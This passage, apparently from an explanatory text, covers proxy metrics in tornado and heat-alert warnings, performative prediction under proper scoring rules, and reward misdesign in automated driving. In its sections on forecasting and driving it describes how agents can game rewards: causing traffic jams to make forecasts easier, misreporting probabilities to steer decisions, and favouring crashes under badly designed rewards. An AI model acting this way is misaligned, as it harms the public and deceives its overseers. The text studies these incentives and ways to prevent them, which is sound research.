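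Brooks and Correia's main explanation is that forecasters began to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. Tornadoes in spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, had led to calls for fewer false alarms. The Weather Service also cut the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which further reduced hit rates and lead times.

The change in threshold is inferred from the pattern of errors. Hits and false alarms fell together, while forecasters' estimated ability to tell tornadic storms from others stayed about the same. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes also barely changed. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which were under no similar pressure, showed little or no change in 2012. The share of tornadoes that got a warning only after touchdown rose from 8.5 per cent in 2011 to 13.9 per cent in 2016, as expected if forecasters were waiting longer.

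Brooks and Correia calculate that when the false alarm ratio is near 75 per cent, as it was before the change, reducing it by one percentage point should lower the hit rate by about two points. Most storms that forecasters consider never produce a tornado, so to improve the ratio slightly they have to drop many warnings, including some correct ones.

Whether this change was worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed tornado does than a false alarm. Suppose that, for every 100 tornadoes, the hit rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent and the false alarm ratio from 75 to 70 per cent. False alarms then fall from 210 to about 117, and 20 more tornadoes arrive without advance warning. The public avoids roughly five false alarms for each warning it loses. If a missed tornado does 50 times as much harm as sheltering unnecessarily, the change increases total harm.

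The actual trade-off was probably less bad than this, because the hit rate fell most for the two weakest categories of tornado. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated how much harm missed tornadoes and false alarms each cause, so the Weather Service was choosing a threshold without the figures it needed.

A later review suggests that the emphasis continued. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Commerce Department's inspector general, assessed tornado warnings up to the 2022 fiscal year. The Weather Service met its target for false alarms (at most 71 per cent) in nine of the 12 years to 2022, but had not met its targets for hit rate (at least 72 per cent) or lead time (at least 13 minutes) since 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the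 cause, although they cite a higher threshold as the explanation in the academic literature.

### Problems with the lead-time score

The official lead time is a poor measure of how much notice people get. Until October 2007, the Weather Service included tornadoes without an advance warning in the average, with a lead time of zero. The official figure was thus the share of tornadoes warned in advance multiplied by the average notice for those tornadoes. With that average notice steady at 18.8 minutes, the rise in the share warned from 26 per cent in 1986 to 66 per cent in 2006 would have lifted the official figure from about 5 minutes to about 12, even though people who received a warning had no more time than before.

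The current method divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over them. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that had been on the ground for seven minutes when the warning came. The tornado lasted 16 minutes, which makes 17 segments. The first seven count as zero and the other ten as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 minutes. The official lead time is therefore 45/17, or 2.65 minutes, although people in the tornado's path at the start had no advance warning.

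This method also gives forecasters credit for long-lasting tornadoes. If the warning comes before touchdown, every extra minute the tornado stays on the ground adds 30 seconds to the official lead time. This is partly reasonable, because people further along the track have longer to prepare, but the score can rise without any improvement in forecasting.

*Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that none of the official measures accounts for how dangerous a tornado is. About 97 per cent of US tornadoes since 2008 have been in the three weakest categories, so weaker tornadoes dominate the averages. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had met its lead-time target for stronger tornadoes throughout, even while missing it for tornadoes overall. An agent trained on the official scores could score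 higher by concentrating on the many weak tornadoes than by concentrating on the few that cause most of the deaths.

Bewley and colleagues therefore recommend adding measures of deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part. It replied that fewer than 1.5 per cent of tornadoes kill anyone, so a measure based on deaths would depend on very few events, and that warnings do little to save buildings. It offered to test a measure of deaths internally and suggested looking at whether warnings help people make informed decisions. The latter could be a better short-term measure, but the Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its warnings.

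Lead time is only a proxy for safety, even when it is measured perfectly. Brooks and Correia cite a 2008 analysis by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that deaths fell as lead times increased up to about 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. Longer notice might still help a hospital or a school. According to the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026), a new forecasting system helped forecasters alert emergency workers in Missouri more than two hours before a strong tornado in March 2025. Better forecasts of this kind can reduce both misses and false alarms, which moving the threshold can't do.

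### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The usual argument for cutting false alarms is that people who have sheltered several times for nothing may ignore the next warning, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. If the effect is strong enough, fewer warnings could save more lives. In the example above, where the hit rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent, the share of people who act on a warning would have to rise by 40 per cent, for instance from 50 to 70 per cent, to make up for the lost warnings.

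It is hard to establish whether people react this way. Brooks and Correia list lost trust in the warning system and extra injuries and deaths among the possible consequences of errors. But they add that people's impressions of how well warnings perform do not necessarily follow the official figures, so a lower false alarm ratio might not increase public trust. In US surveys, emergency managers and the media have indicated that they would tolerate more false alarms in return for longer lead times and greater accuracy.

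Those groups use warnings professionally, and the general public may be less patient with false alarms. The cry-wolf effect is plausible enough to include in D, but without a measurement of its size, it is a weak reason to accept a much lower hit rate.

People may also tire of frequent warnings, even correct ones. A study of heat alerts found signs of this, and its designers gave the agent a fixed number of alerts to limit the problem.

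### An agent that issues heat alerts

Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to decide each day from May to September whether to issue a heat alert in a US county. Because an alert doesn't change the weather, they could replay the real weather from 2006 to 2016 and let the agents choose different days from the Weather Service. They had to estimate only how many people would have gone to hospital.

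They estimated it from the hospital records of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, in 761 counties. The model has two parts:

expected admissions without an alert = baseline
expected admissions with an alert = baseline × (1 − effectiveness)

The baseline admission rate depends on factors such as the heat, the time of year and whether it is a weekend. An alert's effectiveness is between 0 and 1, and it also depends on recent alerts. The agent's reward increases as expected admissions fall. In a typical county, the baseline is about one admission a day for every 10,000 people covered, so an alert that is 10 per cent effective prevents a tenth of an admission among those 10,000 people.

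In the fitted model, an alert was less effective if there had been others recently. To limit this fatigue and allow a fair comparison, Considine and colleagues gave each agent the same number of alerts as the Weather Service had issued in that county and summer. This budget makes D important because an alert in June may prevent some admissions but leaves one fewer for a heatwave in August.

Four standard algorithms were trained for 30 counties and tested on three summers whose weather was kept out of training. All four did worse than the Weather Service, and worse than choosing alert days at random. The agents had trouble saving alerts for later in the summer. This was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking, since the agents scored badly on their own reward.

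Considine and colleagues then allowed alerts only on days that were hot by local standards. For each county, they tried cut-offs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, and kept the one that worked best on weather from similar counties. With this restriction, all four algorithms beat the Weather Service in the simulation.

The extended version of the paper, Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023), converts the results into hospital admissions per summer, scaled up to the 49 million people Medicare covered in 2011:

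| Policy | Estimated admissions compared with the Weather Service |
|---|---|
| Best agent, hot days only | 222 fewer |
| Alert on every day above the local cut-off until the budget runs out | 143 fewer |
| Alert on the hottest days, chosen with hindsight | 113 fewer |
| Alert on random days | 64 more |
| Four standard agents, any day | 301 to 502 more |
| Alert at the national guideline temperatures | 1,388 more |

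A simple rule that needs no reinforcement learning achieves about two-thirds of the best agent's gain. One of the four restricted agents behaved almost exactly like that rule. The best agent issued shorter runs of consecutive alerts, and this spacing seems to account for the rest of its gain.

The hindsight policy is given the whole summer's weather in advance and picks the hottest days, yet the agent's estimated total is better. In the fitted model, alerts can be very effective early in the summer, possibly because people have not yet adapted to the heat. Temperature is therefore only a rough proxy for how much good an alert will do.

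### How certain the gain is

The 222 admissions are a reduction of only 0.03 per cent, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 491 more admissions to 1,131 fewer. The best agent's advantage over the Weather Service across the 30 counties was statistically significant, but that test used the model's average estimate for each county. The wider interval includes uncertainty about the model itself. With that uncertainty included, the agent could be increasing admissions.

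Considine and colleagues also chose counties with many past alerts and gave priority to those where the effectiveness of an alert seemed to vary most from day to day. Choosing the right day should matter more than usual in these counties, so the national figure may be too high. In a stricter test, they trained the best agent on weather from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on 2014 to 2016. The gain shrank to about a sixth and was no longer significant, and in 2016 the agent did slightly worse than the Weather Service. They consider the 2016 result too pessimistic because a working system would retrain every year.

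They argue that even a small gain is worthwhile because moving the same number of alerts to different days costs very little. They estimate that the best agent's alerts prevent about 1.4 per cent of these admissions compared with issuing none. Existing alerts already provide nearly all of that benefit, so the estimate is stronger evidence for having a warning system than for automating one.

The agent's decisions also had to be partly random. On many days, its probability of issuing an alert was below one half even when an alert might be useful. When Considine and colleagues made it always take the more likely action, it issued far fewer alerts, and none in some counties. It then prevented about 800 admissions compared with having no alerts, instead of about 9,900. A public agency might find it hard to explain why chance decided whether a county got a warning, although a human forecaster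 could use the probability as advice.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* tries to make such advice easier to follow. A language model proposes written rules, such as issuing an alert above 105°F if at least three alerts remain, and the agent learns which rule to apply. The training reward also includes a language model's score for how well the rule explains the decision. That score is a proxy too, since a rule can score well without helping a forecaster.

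### Why the estimated reward is also a proxy

Because nobody can observe how many admissions an alert prevents, the agent trains on an estimate. It will favour days when the estimate is high, whether or not the alerts work better on those days.

Suppose an alert cuts admissions by 2 per cent on every hot day, but the estimate for each day has an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If an agent picks the 10 days with the highest estimates out of 100, those estimates will average about 3.8 per cent. The alerts will still cut admissions by only 2 per cent on those days, so the selection gains nothing. This is the same regressional effect as in the example of the 1,000 signal timing plans.

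The signal in the heat data is weak enough that an agent could learn to exploit random errors in the reward model. The model explains only 10 per cent of the variation in admission rates. It explains 88 per cent of the variation in the number of admissions, but mostly because large counties have more patients, which doesn't help the agent choose the days on which to issue warnings. Considine and colleagues reduce the risk by using Bayesian statistics and drawing a new set of plausible model coefficients for every training episode, so the agent can't rely on the errors in a single estimate. This protects against random error as long as the model's assumptions are right.

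The model assumes that an alert can't increase admissions on the day it is issued, so the reward doesn't reflect that harm even if it occurs, and the agent can't learn from it. Forecasters also tend to issue alerts on dangerous days and on consecutive days, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one alert from the effects of the heat and of earlier alerts.

Considine and colleagues left heat stroke out of the reward, though it is the most obvious harm from heat, because earlier research had found more admissions for it when there was an alert, probably because alerts help people recognise the symptoms and seek treatment. Counting these admissions could have penalised the agent for getting sick people to hospital. Leaving them out avoids that mistake, but the agent then gets no credit for preventing heat stroke. It learns only from older people's admissions for blood poisoning, urinary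 infections, diabetes complications and poor circulation. The best days to issue alerts for those patients may differ from the best days for younger people who work outdoors.

The test summers don't remove these problems, because the agent's score still comes from the same reward model. The paper's procedure fits that model to hospital records from every year, including the test years. A high score shows that the agent found good alert days according to the model. To find out whether the agent prevents more illness than the forecasters do, researchers would need admission records from summers when people followed its advice.

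## Forecast accuracy as a goal when the forecaster can act

An agent that controls roads can change the events it predicts, unlike one that issues heat alerts. A control centre might use the same agent to predict jams and time the signals, or to predict flooding in an underpass and operate its pumps and barriers. If the agent is rewarded for accurate predictions, it can increase its reward either by forecasting better or by making the traffic or flooding more predictable.

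### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts under which an honest forecast has the best expected score, provided the forecast can't affect the event. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

loss = (f − y)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.8 for a jam scores 0.04 if the jam forms and 0.64 if it doesn't.

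If the true probability of a jam is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² measures the forecaster's error. It is zero when f equals q, so reporting q honestly minimizes the expected loss. The other term, q(1 − q), is the expected loss that remains even with a perfect forecast, because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.09 when q is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain.

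An agent that controls the signals can change q(1 − q), which a weather forecaster cannot do. Suppose a jam has a probability of 0.6, the agent can raise or lower this by 0.2 by changing the green times, and it forecasts honestly in every case.

| What the agent does | Probability of a jam | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the signals alone | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Makes the jam likelier | 0.8 | 0.16 |
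| Makes the jam less likely | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The agent gains nothing by reducing the probability of a jam by a third, but it cuts its loss by a third if it makes the jam more likely. Anyone who compared the forecasts with what happened would find nothing wrong, because jams forecast at 80 per cent form 80 per cent of the time.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't always encourage harm. If the probability of a jam started at 0.3, preventing the jam would give a loss of 0.09 and encouraging it would give 0.25. The agent minimises its loss by moving the probability to whichever end of its achievable range is further from 0.5. For rare events, including most floods, the action that improves accuracy therefore usually also serves the public. Accuracy and the public interest conflict on roads that are jammed more than half the time, where drivers most need help.

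The conflict is worse if the agent's own decisions determine the event. An agent that predicts whether an underpass will be open at six o'clock, and also controls the barrier, can get a perfect score by predicting closure and closing the underpass every evening. Changing the scoring rule would not remove the problem because, according to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), all strictly proper rules give better expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme.

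### Three ways to make forecasting easier

An agent can influence an event directly by changing the signals. It can also influence the event just by publishing a forecast, if people respond to it. Researchers call this performative prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a forecaster who finds traffic on one highway hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends everyone to another road that is easier to predict.

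The probabilities in the following case come from a more abstract example in the same paper. Suppose repairs close a tunnel, and the operator asks an agent how likely each of two diversions is to stay clear. The true probabilities are 50 per cent for Route A and 25 per cent for Route B. If the agent reports both honestly, the operator chooses Route A, and the agent's expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 20 per cent for Route A instead, the operator chooses Route B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19, but drivers are sent onto a road that jams 75 per cent of the time rather than 50 per cent. The forecast for Route B is correct, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong, because that route is not used.

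An agent with no influence over traffic can still lower its average loss by choosing which events to forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average loss of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. An agent with an average loss of 0.09 would therefore do best to skip any junction with a jam probability between 10 and 90 per cent. Requiring a forecast for every junction at every hour removes this choice.

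The grading period also affects which forecast scores best. Some forecasting platforms averaged a forecaster's losses only up to the moment a question was settled. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. For those two weeks, a forecast of 74 per cent has the best expected score, because the two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 4 per cent of it if it doesn't, so a false alarm barely affects the score. A city would make the same mistake if it averaged a flood forecaster's losses only up to the first flood of the season. Weighting each day by its share of the full planned season corrects this.

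### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning often prevents the event it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the collisions don't happen, so an accuracy score would count those alerts as errors.

Suppose that after heavy rain there is a 90 per cent chance that a car will get trapped in an underpass, or 2 per cent if the operator lowers a barrier. The operator lowers it whenever the forecast chance is above 50 per cent.

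| Forecast | Barrier | Chance of a trapped car | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Down | 2% | 0.79 |
| 50% | Up | 90% | 0.25 |
| 2% | Up | 90% | 0.86 |

No forecast is correct here, because a high one makes the event unlikely and a low one leaves it likely. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent has the lowest loss, 0.25 whether or not the event happens, but it gives no useful information and leaves the barrier up. A forecast high enough to lower the barrier and protect drivers has about three times that loss.

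The agent could instead forecast the depth of the water, which the barrier doesn't change, but this stops working if the agent also runs the pumps. Boeken and colleagues recommend a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action. "Two per cent with the barrier down, 90 per cent with it up" is correct whichever the operator chooses. But the agent in the tunnel example manipulated this kind of forecast, so conditional forecasts allow the agent to be honest without ensuring that honesty earns the most reward.

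Successful warnings can also bias the records used to train later forecasters. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If operators have always closed an underpass when the water was deep, a model trained on accident records could similarly predict that deep water is safe.

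### Forecasters with the power or a motive to interfere

The theory began with people who bet on events they might be able to cause. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) discusses prediction markets, where traders profit by forecasting correctly. A market on whether a company will launch a product on time could reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. Shi, Conitzer and Guo worked out which proper scoring rules give forecasters no reason to do harm. In the worst case, these rules require the organiser to pay more than under an ordinary scheme, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. A plausible reason is that any one of them might be able to cause the harm, so each needs a large enough stake in preventing it.

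In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied forecasters who can't affect the event they predict but want a particular decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park but hire a banquet hall instead if the probability of rain is too high. The local forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

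An agent rewarded for both accurate flood forecasts and fast traffic could have a stake in whether roads stay open. Suppose the operator closes a road when the forecast probability of flooding reaches 40 per cent, and the true probability is 45 per cent. Reporting 39 per cent keeps the road open and raises the agent's expected Brier loss by only 0.06² = 0.0036. If the reward for keeping traffic moving outweighs that loss, the agent does better by understating the danger. The added loss is smallest when the true probability is close to the threshold.

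Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster an amount that cancels the private benefit. The mayor would pay the forecaster extra if the ceremony were held in the park, so that both venues were equally attractive to the forecaster, and add an ordinary proper score. The payment cancels the benefit exactly only if the mayor knows what the hall is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows this roughly, both the forecaster's misreporting and the harm to the decision are still limited, and the limits are tighter if the score penalizes errors most heavily near the threshold. Designers know more about an agent's stake than the mayor does about the forecaster's, because they wrote the reward, but they would still have to estimate how much traffic reward the agent loses from each closure.

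In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) turned to forecasters who want only a good score but whose forecasts change the event. In one of the paper's two models, the probability drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability

A jam forecast could make a jam more likely if it led everyone to leave the office early at the same time. If α is 0.4 and the probability of a jam was 0.6 before the forecast, a forecast of 0.8 has the lowest expected Brier loss. That forecast raises the probability to 0.68, so the forecaster has made the jam more likely and also overstated its probability.

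In Chan's other model, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, as when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast as certain to jam. The best forecast then understates the forecaster's confidence. Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in both models unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan also considers audits, in which the forecaster is penalized if caught misreporting. If the expected penalty is 0.8 times the square of the misreport, the best forecast in the drift example falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.6 without reaching it. One simple solution Chan offers is a constant score, like a fixed salary. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, because only the audit penalty depends on its report.

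Chan doubts that this would carry over to algorithms, because it is unclear how to make an algorithm bear the cost of an audit. A designer could subtract a penalty from an agent's reward, but the auditor would need an independent estimate of the true probability, which would make the agent's forecast unnecessary whenever there was an audit.

### Two outcomes and more than two

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, removed the assumption that the event responds in a particular way. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent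 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score doesn't distinguish between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably collapse.

They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. But the dishonesty is limited. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the drift example, this bound is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12, exactly the gap between 80 and 68 per cent.

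For a forecast with two outcomes, such as "jam" or "no jam", a designer who knows the forecast's maximum influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as desired, but the rule must penalize errors very unevenly. Suppose a change of 10 percentage points in the forecast can move the probability by up to 5 points, and the gap must stay below one point. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, the rule must then weight accuracy about 65 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one half. Halving the permitted gap raises the ratio to about 4,200. They note that a model trained this way might become much worse at forecasting in the range where errors are penalized lightly, and they prove that every rule with a small enough gap has this defect.

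With three or more outcomes, such as "clear", "slow" and "jammed", no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest gap a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. A city that wants honest forecasts from an influential forecaster therefore has a reason to ask yes-or-no questions, even if drivers would prefer more detail.

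To estimate how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes, and scored forecasts with the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The simulations show that the errors don't depend on a specially constructed example, although the situations weren't based on any real system.

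### Learners that change their own data

These results describe the forecast that would score best, which training may not find. Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to past records, so it doesn't reward the model for influencing the future. Hudson lists several ways an incentive to do so could still arise: the model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, developers might keep whichever models score best, or a model trained on past data might behave differently once it can affect events. Reinforcement learning creates the incentive directly, because it rewards an action for its consequences, including easier forecasts.

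Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would change their own future data when their training was meant to ignore the future. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Predicting more than 0.5 for one was a mistake, but it removed the randomness from the other at the next step. In a second test, an agent chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by a full point. The agent's discount factor was zero, so it should have considered only the immediate reward and always defected.

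With the simplest training methods, learners almost never exploited the future benefit. Many did so when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to improve its own conditions scored higher, so the procedure copied it. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

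A city could create the same pressure without any special algorithm. If it renewed contracts only with the traffic-control companies that had the most accurate forecasts, the companies it kept might include some whose signals made traffic predictable, even if nobody had intended this.

Another common algorithm, Q-learning, also failed in three of five runs, with no population involved. In those runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, cooperation tended to coincide with the good conditions that earlier cooperation had created, and the algorithm credited the current action for their benefits. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee that an agent will ignore its influence on later events.

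Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would get any later reward from its actions. In both tests this brought the behaviour close to normal levels, although with ten learners and very frequent replacement, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the audience and its interests faster. A traffic authority could try rotating agents among similar junctions, but the mixed results suggest it shouldn't rely on rotation alone.

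Hudson later tested the problem in a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model predicted what would follow from each action, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Training took into account how each prediction affected that choice. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but its average accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the time of the drop. The model was steering the choice towards actions whose consequences were easy to predict, as in the tunnel example.

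As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind with an agent that controls traffic signals, road closures or flood warnings. The algebra of the Brier score applies to such agents as it does to any other forecaster. It is unknown whether one would discover the incentive in realistic traffic, where the effect of a green light on later predictability is small and noisy. It is plausible, because the agents that parked a car on an on-ramp also found a high-reward strategy that nobody had intended.

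### Separating the forecaster from the controller

The simplest precaution is to let one program forecast and another control the signals. If the forecaster learns only from past records, it gets no reward for making traffic predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the results of its latest forecasts leads, under suitable conditions, to a fixed point. Which one depends on where the forecaster started. Training doesn't select the one with the best score, so the forecaster could still reach a bad one, such as the forecast of a 90 per cent chance of a bank run.

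A forecaster that is separate from the controller needs information about the controller's planned actions and must be retrained whenever the controller's policy changes. If the designers train the two programs together on a shared accuracy score, the original incentive returns, because the controller is rewarded for making traffic easier to predict. Even a forecaster with no control over the signals can still influence traffic if operators or drivers respond to its forecasts.

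### Grading only forecasts that nobody acted on

A city could hide a random sample of forecasts from everyone and grade only those. A hidden forecast can't change anyone's behaviour, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. If the agent also controls the signals, the city would have to run them on a fixed timing plan during the graded periods, starting early enough for any queues the agent had created to clear beforehand.

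Hiding some forecasts is practical for jams, since a busy network produces many every hour and hiding a few does little harm, but it isn't practical for floods. Suppose a city has 50 underpasses that each flood twice a year. If the city hides one forecast in a hundred, it can grade the forecast for only about one flood a year, and drivers get no warning of that flood.

The forecasts to be graded have to be sampled at random. Grading only those that didn't trigger a response takes no extra work, but it again lets the agent choose which cases it is graded on. If the city acts on every forecast above 10 per cent, the agent can avoid being graded on a difficult case by forecasting 11 per cent, and the city would then issue needless warnings.

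Another option is to randomise the response. Yiling Chen and others showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can give forecasters an incentive to report conditional forecasts honestly by taking every action with some probability and giving more weight to the scores for rarely chosen actions. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Few operators would agree, for example, to leave a flooding road open one time in a hundred.

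### Changing the score

Since the incentive comes from q(1 − q), a designer could try to subtract that term and leave only the forecaster's error. Nobody knows q, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error from repeated cases. If the agent makes the same forecast f on n comparable days, and jams form on a share s of them, the score is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s, so the expected score is (f − q)². In the earlier example, an honest agent's expected loss is now zero whether the jam's probability is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so it gains nothing by causing the jam.

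The agent gains nothing by preventing it either. But an imperfect forecaster might still have a reason to interfere, because closing a road makes its traffic easy to forecast without error. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for every action the forecast covers. Weekday rush hours could supply them, but serious floods are rare and differ from one another.

Hudson proposes making two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, so making the event easier to predict improves both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, a decision-maker can use their conditional forecasts to find the best action. In the artificial setting with eight actions, competitive training prevented the manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it.

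The method fails if a forecaster can influence the event it predicts. A LessWrong exchange titled *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raises the case of a forecaster who bribes the leading candidate to withdraw from an election and then bets on somebody else. The person replying concedes the point but adds that by default a predictive model can only predict. An agent that controls the signals, however, could secretly raise the probability of a jam from its rival's forecast of 0.6 to 0.8, forecast 0.8 itself, and beat the rival by an expected (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Competition could therefore help with published forecasts, but only after the city has taken the controls away from both forecasters.

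### Rewarding outcomes instead

If an agent's decisions matter more than its forecasts, the designer can reward it for outcomes on the road. The heat-alert agents were similarly rewarded based on estimated hospital admissions, not on how accurately they forecast them. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert who both recommends an action and predicts its result. According to Hudson, their work shows that a decision-maker can get the best action by letting the expert choose it and paying the expert in proportion to how good the outcome is.

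Rewarding the agent for outcomes requires a measure of how well things turn out, and designers use proxies because that is hard to define. Accuracy is attractive partly because it seems to spare them from deciding how many minutes of delay are worth one flooded car. With an outcome reward they have to decide, and a wrong answer can lead to the same failures that rewarding average speed and queue length produced. An agent rewarded only for outcomes also has no reason to report probabilities more accurately than is needed to get the right action chosen.

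Boeken and colleagues suggest adding a reward for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that no gain in accuracy can make a worse action score higher than a better one. When two signal plans are almost equally good, the accuracy reward must be very small, and its effect might be lost in the noise of training.

The jam example shows how the balance works. Suppose the agent's total loss is its Brier loss plus a penalty c for each jam. Encouraging the jam gives an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.8c, and discouraging it gives 0.24 + 0.4c. Prevention therefore wins if c is more than 0.2. If the agent can choose any probability between a and b, prevention wins when

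c > a + b − 1

Because a and b are probabilities, a penalty of 1 is always enough for a single forecast. But a real system would probably forecast the same jam many times, such as every five minutes during the hour before it might form. Twelve such forecasts multiply the gain in accuracy by twelve, so c would have to exceed 2.4 in this example, and with a penalty of 1 the agent would again do better by causing the jam.

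## Testing a reward function before an agent is trained on it

The size of one penalty can determine whether an agent prevents a traffic jam or causes one. A designer can often find a penalty that is too large or too small by working out by hand the total reward for a few invented episodes. This takes much less time than training an agent, and it puts nobody at risk.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) proposed eight checks of this kind and applied them to rewards from 19 published papers on automated driving. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the authors.

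### Ranking the same trips

The simplest check compares the total rewards of two trips that almost everybody would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reconstructed reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

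Another of the seven reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which a car makes up for by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a one-kilometre route, a car earns about 501 points if it drives halfway, leaves its lane and crashes, and nothing if it stays parked.

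Average speed also fails this check, because it scores the blocked on-ramp higher than normal merging. A designer could have compared those two episodes and rejected the reward before training an agent, but it is hard to think of the blocked ramp in advance.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still allow far too many crashes. Suppose an agent gets +1 for arriving, −20 for crashing and 0 for staying put. If it crashes on a share c of its trips, its average reward is

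(1 − c) × 1 − c × 20 = 1 − 21c

This is above zero whenever c is less than 1/21, so the agent does better by driving than by staying put as long as it crashes on fewer than 1 trip in 21. For a commuter, that threshold is about one crash every two weeks.

Knox and colleagues call the break-even probability an indifference point and convert it into the distance driven per crash. They calculated it for the two rewards that had passed the parking test. One of these trains a car to cross a junction, with +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Driving breaks even with waiting when the car crashes on about one trip in six. The small time penalty makes a large difference, because if waiting scored 0, the break-even rate would be about one crash in 14 trips.

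Under the stricter of the two rewards, driving breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes 2,000 times less often than that. Their estimates imply that a sober driver of the same age travels roughly 75,000 kilometres per crash. In the example with +1 and −20, the size of the penalty is the number of successful trips that make up for one crash. If each trip were ten kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 7,500 for driving to break even at the sober teenager's crash rate.

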